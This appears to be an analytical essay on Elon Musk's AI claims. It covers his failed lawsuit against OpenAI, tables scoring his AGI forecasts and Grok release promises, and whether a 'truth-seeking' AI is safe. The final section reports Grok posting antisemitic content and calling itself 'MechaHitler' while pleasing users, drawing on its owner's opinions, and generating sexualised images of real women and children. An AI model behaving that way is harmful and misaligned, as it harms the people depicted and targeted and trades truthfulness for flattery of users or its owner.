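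One could reasonably reply to Cohen that a person can think a charity has become too close to a company without knowing that anyone has broken the law, and that Musk did not mention shares or restructuring in his one-line reaction to a licensing deal. Musk's February 2020 post is harder to explain away, because in it he agreed with a concern about the turn to profit itself. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reported that the jury found he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. Nobody has published the jurors' reasoning, so how much weight they gave the post is unknown.

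The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims. She said that there was substantial evidence for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Unless an appeal succeeds, Musk cannot recover anything on these claims or use them to force OpenAI to restructure. The court did not decide whether his donations had created a trust, whether Altman and Brockman had violated it or whether they had enriched themselves unfairly.

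### Posts after the verdict

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" on X and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). He was right that the jury had not judged the merits, since the verdict form covered only timing. But he also wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when, though no court has found that they did so.

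He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". In the same post, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), he accused her of giving people a "free license to loot charities" as long as they could hide it for a few years. This misses the defence's argument, since Microsoft's lawyer had said that Musk knew enough to complain in 2020, and he had complained to millions of people. DESIblitz, a British lifestyle site, says he later deleted the post.

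Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when time ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has done so.

In a different case, xAI's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit in July. xAI had accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, and a federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 June (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) records the notice of appeal.

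### Anthropic, a competitor that pays him

OpenAI says Musk's motives are commercial. If that is right, he should be hardest on companies that take customers from xAI and gentler with those that pay him. His conduct towards OpenAI since 2023 fits this explanation well. xAI trails far behind OpenAI in usage, and Musk had already started xAI when the lawsuits and the nickname came. xAI also sued Apple and OpenAI over the integration of ChatGPT into the iPhone. Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reports that xAI settled with Apple but kept its claims against OpenAI.

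The early posts fit less well, because Musk was criticising OpenAI's secrecy and its turn to profit three years before he founded xAI. He was not neutral in 2020, since Tesla had been competing with OpenAI for staff, but he had no chatbot to sell.

Anthropic is a better test because it both competes with xAI and buys computing power from SpaceX. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was research director at OpenAI in February 2020, when Musk posted, "Confidence in Dario for safety is not high." In September 2026, when SpaceX was already selling computing power to Anthropic, Musk posted that Amodei was right about the dangers of AI. Musk had been warning of the same dangers since 2014, so he could have agreed with Amodei even without the contract.

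Musk also mocked Anthropic despite its contract with SpaceX. In November he posted sarcastically that it might create the superintelligence it feared. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, making it SpaceX's largest customer. The mockery is only modest evidence against the commercial explanation, because a joke is unlikely to endanger a contract of that size when the customer needs the computers. Anthropic is also a competitor, so someone determined to find a commercial motive could find one behind either praise or mockery.

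Musk's history with OpenAI explains more of the difference. He gave it tens of millions of dollars, tried to run it, predicted it would fail and then watched it succeed without him. He has no such history with Anthropic. Commercial interest probably helps explain how hard he has fought OpenAI since 2023, but it doesn't explain well why he turned against the company in the first place.

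## Predictions of AGI and announcements about Grok, checked against events

In the table below, AGI means a system that matches a competent adult at any intellectual task. A prediction is missed if its target date passed without the event, open if the date is still ahead, and untestable if no event could show it to be false. A machine smarter than any single human would also be AGI, so a prediction of one is missed if AGI has not arrived by the target date. Where Musk named only a year, the target date is the last day of that year, which gives him the benefit of the doubt.

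| Date | Venue | Prediction | Target date | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | *New York Times* interview | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | July 2025 | Under 5 years | Missed |
| May 2022 | Post | AGI by 2029 | End of 2029 | 7 years 7 months | Open |
| 13 March 2024 | Post | Smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | 21 months | Missed |
| 13 March 2024 | Same post | Smarter than all humans combined | End of 2029 | 5 years 9 months | Open |
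| May 2024 | Reply | AGI "next year" | End of 2025 | 19 months | Missed |
| December 2024 | Post | Smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | 12 months | Missed |
| December 2024 | Same post | Perhaps smarter than all humans | 2027 or 2028 | 3 to 4 years | Open |
| January 2026 | Post | "We have entered the Singularity" | Already happened | None | Untestable |
| 22 June 2026 | Post | Beyond all human intelligence | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 | 4 to 5 years | Open |
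| 22 November 2026 | Reply | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Already happened | None | Untestable as worded |

The wording of the 2020 interview and the March 2024 post comes from Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous archive of failed predictions. The May 2024 reply was to Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who had asked, "How long until AGI?"

The best evidence that the 2025 forecasts failed comes from Musk. *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (Gizmodo, 2025), citing Business Insider, reports that he told xAI's staff in December 2025 that the company might achieve AGI as soon as 2026, which implies he did not think AGI existed yet.

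### How the dates moved

Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will 'make AGI' after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) describes a pattern in which Musk makes a bold prediction, misses the date and sets a later one. This fits his forecasts since 2024, in which AGI by 2025 became AGI by 2026, but not his earlier ones. In 2020 he expected machines far smarter than people by the middle of 2025. In 2022 he predicted AGI, a lower bar, by 2029. In 2024 he moved that date four years earlier. The 2029 deadline was still more than five years away, so he was not replacing a forecast that had already failed.

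OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2024 forecasts, and many researchers shortened their estimates. Musk founded xAI in the same period. In April 2024 he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and that chip shortages were easing. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that Musk was then trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI at a valuation of $18 billion. He had both new evidence and a new incentive, and the forecasts alone can't show which influenced him.

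Musk's forecast for when AI would surpass all humans combined moved earlier, then later. In March 2024 he predicted 2029, that December he predicted 2027 or 2028, and in June 2026 he predicted 2030 or 2031. He made the last prediction five months after announcing that the singularity had begun.

The forecast with the best prospects is the one from 2022, which was also the most cautious.

### Marcus's bets and objections

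Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI, offered to bet $100,000 against that forecast. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, give the terms. To count as AGI, a system would have to pass at least three of these five tests:

1. Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
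2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Other experts joined in and raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk did not respond. In April 2024 Marcus offered him another bet, for $1 million, that AI would not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Musk didn't accept, and he would have lost.

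By the summer of 2026 Musk was making claims about the present as well as predictions. "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity," he posted in late July, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Sam Altman had said much the same on a podcast. Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* objected that neither man had defined the word, and reviewed the definitions others have used.

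If the singularity means technology beyond human control, Marcus argued, people can still switch these systems off. If it means people merging with machines, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil defines it, brain implants are nowhere near good enough. If it means a point past which nobody can foresee events, he didn't think that had arrived either. The most demanding definition comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person and so can design still better machines. To judge whether AI met this definition, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about 18 months earlier. By his count, AI could do no more than two of them. He also pointed to companies that had cut staff because of AI and were quietly hiring people again.

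His count soon looked out of date. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with Anthropic's model Claude over about six weeks. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), it consisted of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. The organisations behind Lean certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

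Marcus's ten tasks include making scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre, and a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics is at least comparable, although Alpöge guided the work. The proof also bears on the fifth test from 2022, because a model that can help produce 17 million lines of checked mathematics can probably also translate most published proofs into formal ones. The remaining difficulty is ensuring that the formal statement means the same as the original. Three days later, Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems differ, and acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the statements matched.

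In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) had complained in September about critics who dismiss each feat as soon as a machine performs it. He recalled that twenty years ago, sceptics said the time to panic would be when AI solved problems like these. His complaint applies less to Marcus than to most sceptics, because Marcus published his tests in advance. Still, Marcus's later list is harder than his first, since it also includes writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

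The proof doesn't refute his main argument, though. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, and AI is still much weaker at open-ended research, where no program can check the answer. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist working with OpenAI, supplied the strategy for a result on the Standard Model of particle physics, and the company's GPT-6 Astra then worked out the detailed proof. Craig called the result much more an answer in principle than in practice. A theory of quantum gravity that another OpenAI researcher wrote with the same model remained unverified and contested in late November. People still choose research goals and check results, as Axios noted in the summer, and no company has fully automated the cycle in which AI builds its own successor.

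The evidence on foresight has moved slightly against Marcus. VentureBeat reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, brought his AGI forecast forward on 25 November after keeping it unchanged for nearly two decades. If even steady forecasters are revising their dates, the future has become harder to predict, though far from impossible.

### What arrived in November

Musk's declaration of 22 November was a reply to Liv Boeree, a science communicator and former poker champion. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a thread on the forum Free Republic, quotes the reply as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". According to the thread, Musk also used the phrase "Welcome to the singularity" that day about a version of Tesla's driving software that was supposedly 25 times safer, although safer driving has nothing to do with machines that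 redesign themselves.

The term "super intelligence" is a bigger problem because it has also been the administration's name for all AI since Donald Trump's order of late September. Trump said he disliked the word "artificial", so he was not announcing a technical milestone. Pearl reported that when Musk adopted the term on 4 October, he wrote that it was better, then replied to himself, "It always was", with the cover of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The reply linked Trump's label to Bostrom's idea, leaving it unclear which one Musk meant.

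On the day of the declaration, he was still using the new term to mean AI in general. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes another post from 22 November, in which he said a SpaceX landing had not used AI, "but we will be using a lot of SI in the future". In the reply to Boeree, he seems to have meant something stronger by "super intelligence", since AI had already existed for decades and its arrival would not have needed announcing. The word "unequivocal" and the date, two days after the Riemann proof, also suggest the stronger meaning.

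Musk later said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet his definition of superintelligence because it would show an ability beyond that of current humans, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* (2026). The article calls the hypothesis unresolved, but Lean had already checked the proof by then, so superintelligence had arrived by his definition. His definition is easy to meet, however, because AI systems had already solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and any of those would also count as a result that humans had not reached. The usual definition covers nearly every field, so one proof is not enough to meet it. Musk added that AI can now solve more problems than remain unsolved, which nobody could check because the problems can't be counted.

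Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI research, was more careful about the same event. He posted that superintelligence "is arriving" and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and no longer intelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*).

### Promised and actual versions of Grok

Musk's announcements about Grok usually have a date and a named product, which makes them the easiest of his AI posts to score.

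| Promise | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of the first Grok model | 11 March 2024 | That week | Released on 17 March 2024 |
| Grok 3 | July 2024 | End of 2024 | Released on 17 February 2025 |
| Grok 3.5 | April 2025 | The following week | Never released; Grok 4 came out in July |
| Grok 5 | August 2025 | End of 2025 | Not released by 10 November 2026 |
| Open release of Grok 3 | August 2025 | About February 2026 | Unclear |
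| A new model trained from scratch every month | 28 June 2026 | July to December 2026 | One a month until September, none in October |

Grok 3 was about seven weeks late, which is unremarkable for a large model. Grok 5 has been delayed much longer. In November 2025 Musk moved it to the first quarter of 2026, but a year later xAI was still preparing Grok 4.8. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported on 11 November that Grok 4.8 had just entered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Musk said a rewrite of the company's software was one reason for the delay.

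That delay broke his latest promise. He had announced in June that xAI would release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The first three arrived on time, with Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Three major releases in under three months is fast, though the version numbers don't show whether xAI trained each model from scratch.

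Musk's AGI forecasts also depend on Grok 5, which has not been released. In September 2025 he posted that xAI had "a chance of reaching AGI with Grok 5" and added, "Never thought that before." The Independent reported this as a claim that Grok 5 would reach AGI, which is stronger than what he wrote. On 18 October he put the probability at 10 per cent "and rising". But TeslaMagz, a fan site, also quotes him as saying that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI". That is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent estimate, which implies that Grok 5 will probably not reach AGI. If it does not, that would refute only the statement quoted by TeslaMagz.

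Musk has a mixed record on open releases. He kept his 2024 promise of an open release, which he posted days after suing OpenAI, partly over its secrecy. At the launch of Grok 3, he said xAI would release Grok 2 openly within a few months, once the new model was stable. xAI did so six months later, in August 2025, under a licence that restricts using the model to train others. xAI was more open with Grok 2 than OpenAI was with its best models of the same period, but it released Grok 2 only after replacing it. By then xAI was also keeping its best work closed, as Musk accused OpenAI of doing.

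Musk's claims that Grok led its competitors had some support in 2025. He called Grok 3 the "smartest AI on Earth" before its release, and an early version took first place in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. In July, Grok 4 scored 73 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, against 70 for the best models from OpenAI and Google. It also reportedly beat its rivals on tests of abstract reasoning. These leads were narrow, and they fall far short of supporting Musk's claim that Grok was "better than PhD level" in every subject.

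Musk made more modest claims in 2026. He wrote in June that early tests put Grok 4.5 "close to, perhaps exceeding" Anthropic's Claude Opus, and at its release he called it "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper. *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026) reported that xAI claimed in August that Grok 4.6 was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Grok was probably not in the lead, since a company that chooses its own tests has an incentive to pick flattering ones, and even those showed only rough equality.

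### Would a truth-seeking AI be safe?

Musk also claims that Grok is "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he repeated this for Grok 4.5. He means it as a safety argument as well as a sales pitch. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. He has also argued that forcing an AI to lie is dangerous, citing HAL 9000, the film computer that kills astronauts after being ordered to conceal the purpose of their mission.

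The second argument is better, because people can correct a machine more easily if it reports honestly what it knows and intends. The flaw in the first is that being interested in people doesn't mean caring about them. Biologists find mice interesting and still dissect them. A curious superintelligence might keep a few people for study, or learn all it wanted about humanity and lose interest. An accurate picture of the world also doesn't determine a machine's goals, which was Bostrom's point about intelligence.

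Training a model to seek truth also requires someone to decide what counts as true. In June 2025 Musk posted that xAI would use Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, removing errors, and then train on the result. The Independent reported that Grok 4, released the next month, drew on Musk's own posts to inform its answers. A model that consults its owner's opinions on a disputed question is searching for his view rather than the truth.

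On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, in antisemitic posts, the chatbot's account on X praised Hitler, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) covered the episode alongside the launch of Grok 4, which xAI introduced on 10 July as "the world's most powerful AI model". Musk posted that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". xAI apologised and blamed a change, live for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to fear offending people who are politically correct.

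By Musk's own explanation, Grok was trying to please users when it should have been looking for the truth. xAI had set out to build a truth-seeker, and a few lines of instructions were enough to undo that work. The theory therefore offers little reassurance about Grok, even if a defender could say it survives because a real truth-seeker would not have praised Hitler.

Around the start of 2026, X users began asking Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Musk at first responded with laughing emojis to some of the pictures of people in bikinis. On 3 January he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X then limited image generation to paying users, and in mid-January it stopped Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing.

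On 14 January Musk posted that he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok, "Literally zero". This denial did not cover many of the complaints, which concerned children in underwear or bikinis. He also wrote that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. That rule concerns legality, not truthfulness. A perfectly truthful model could still make a fake picture for anyone who asks and label it as fake.
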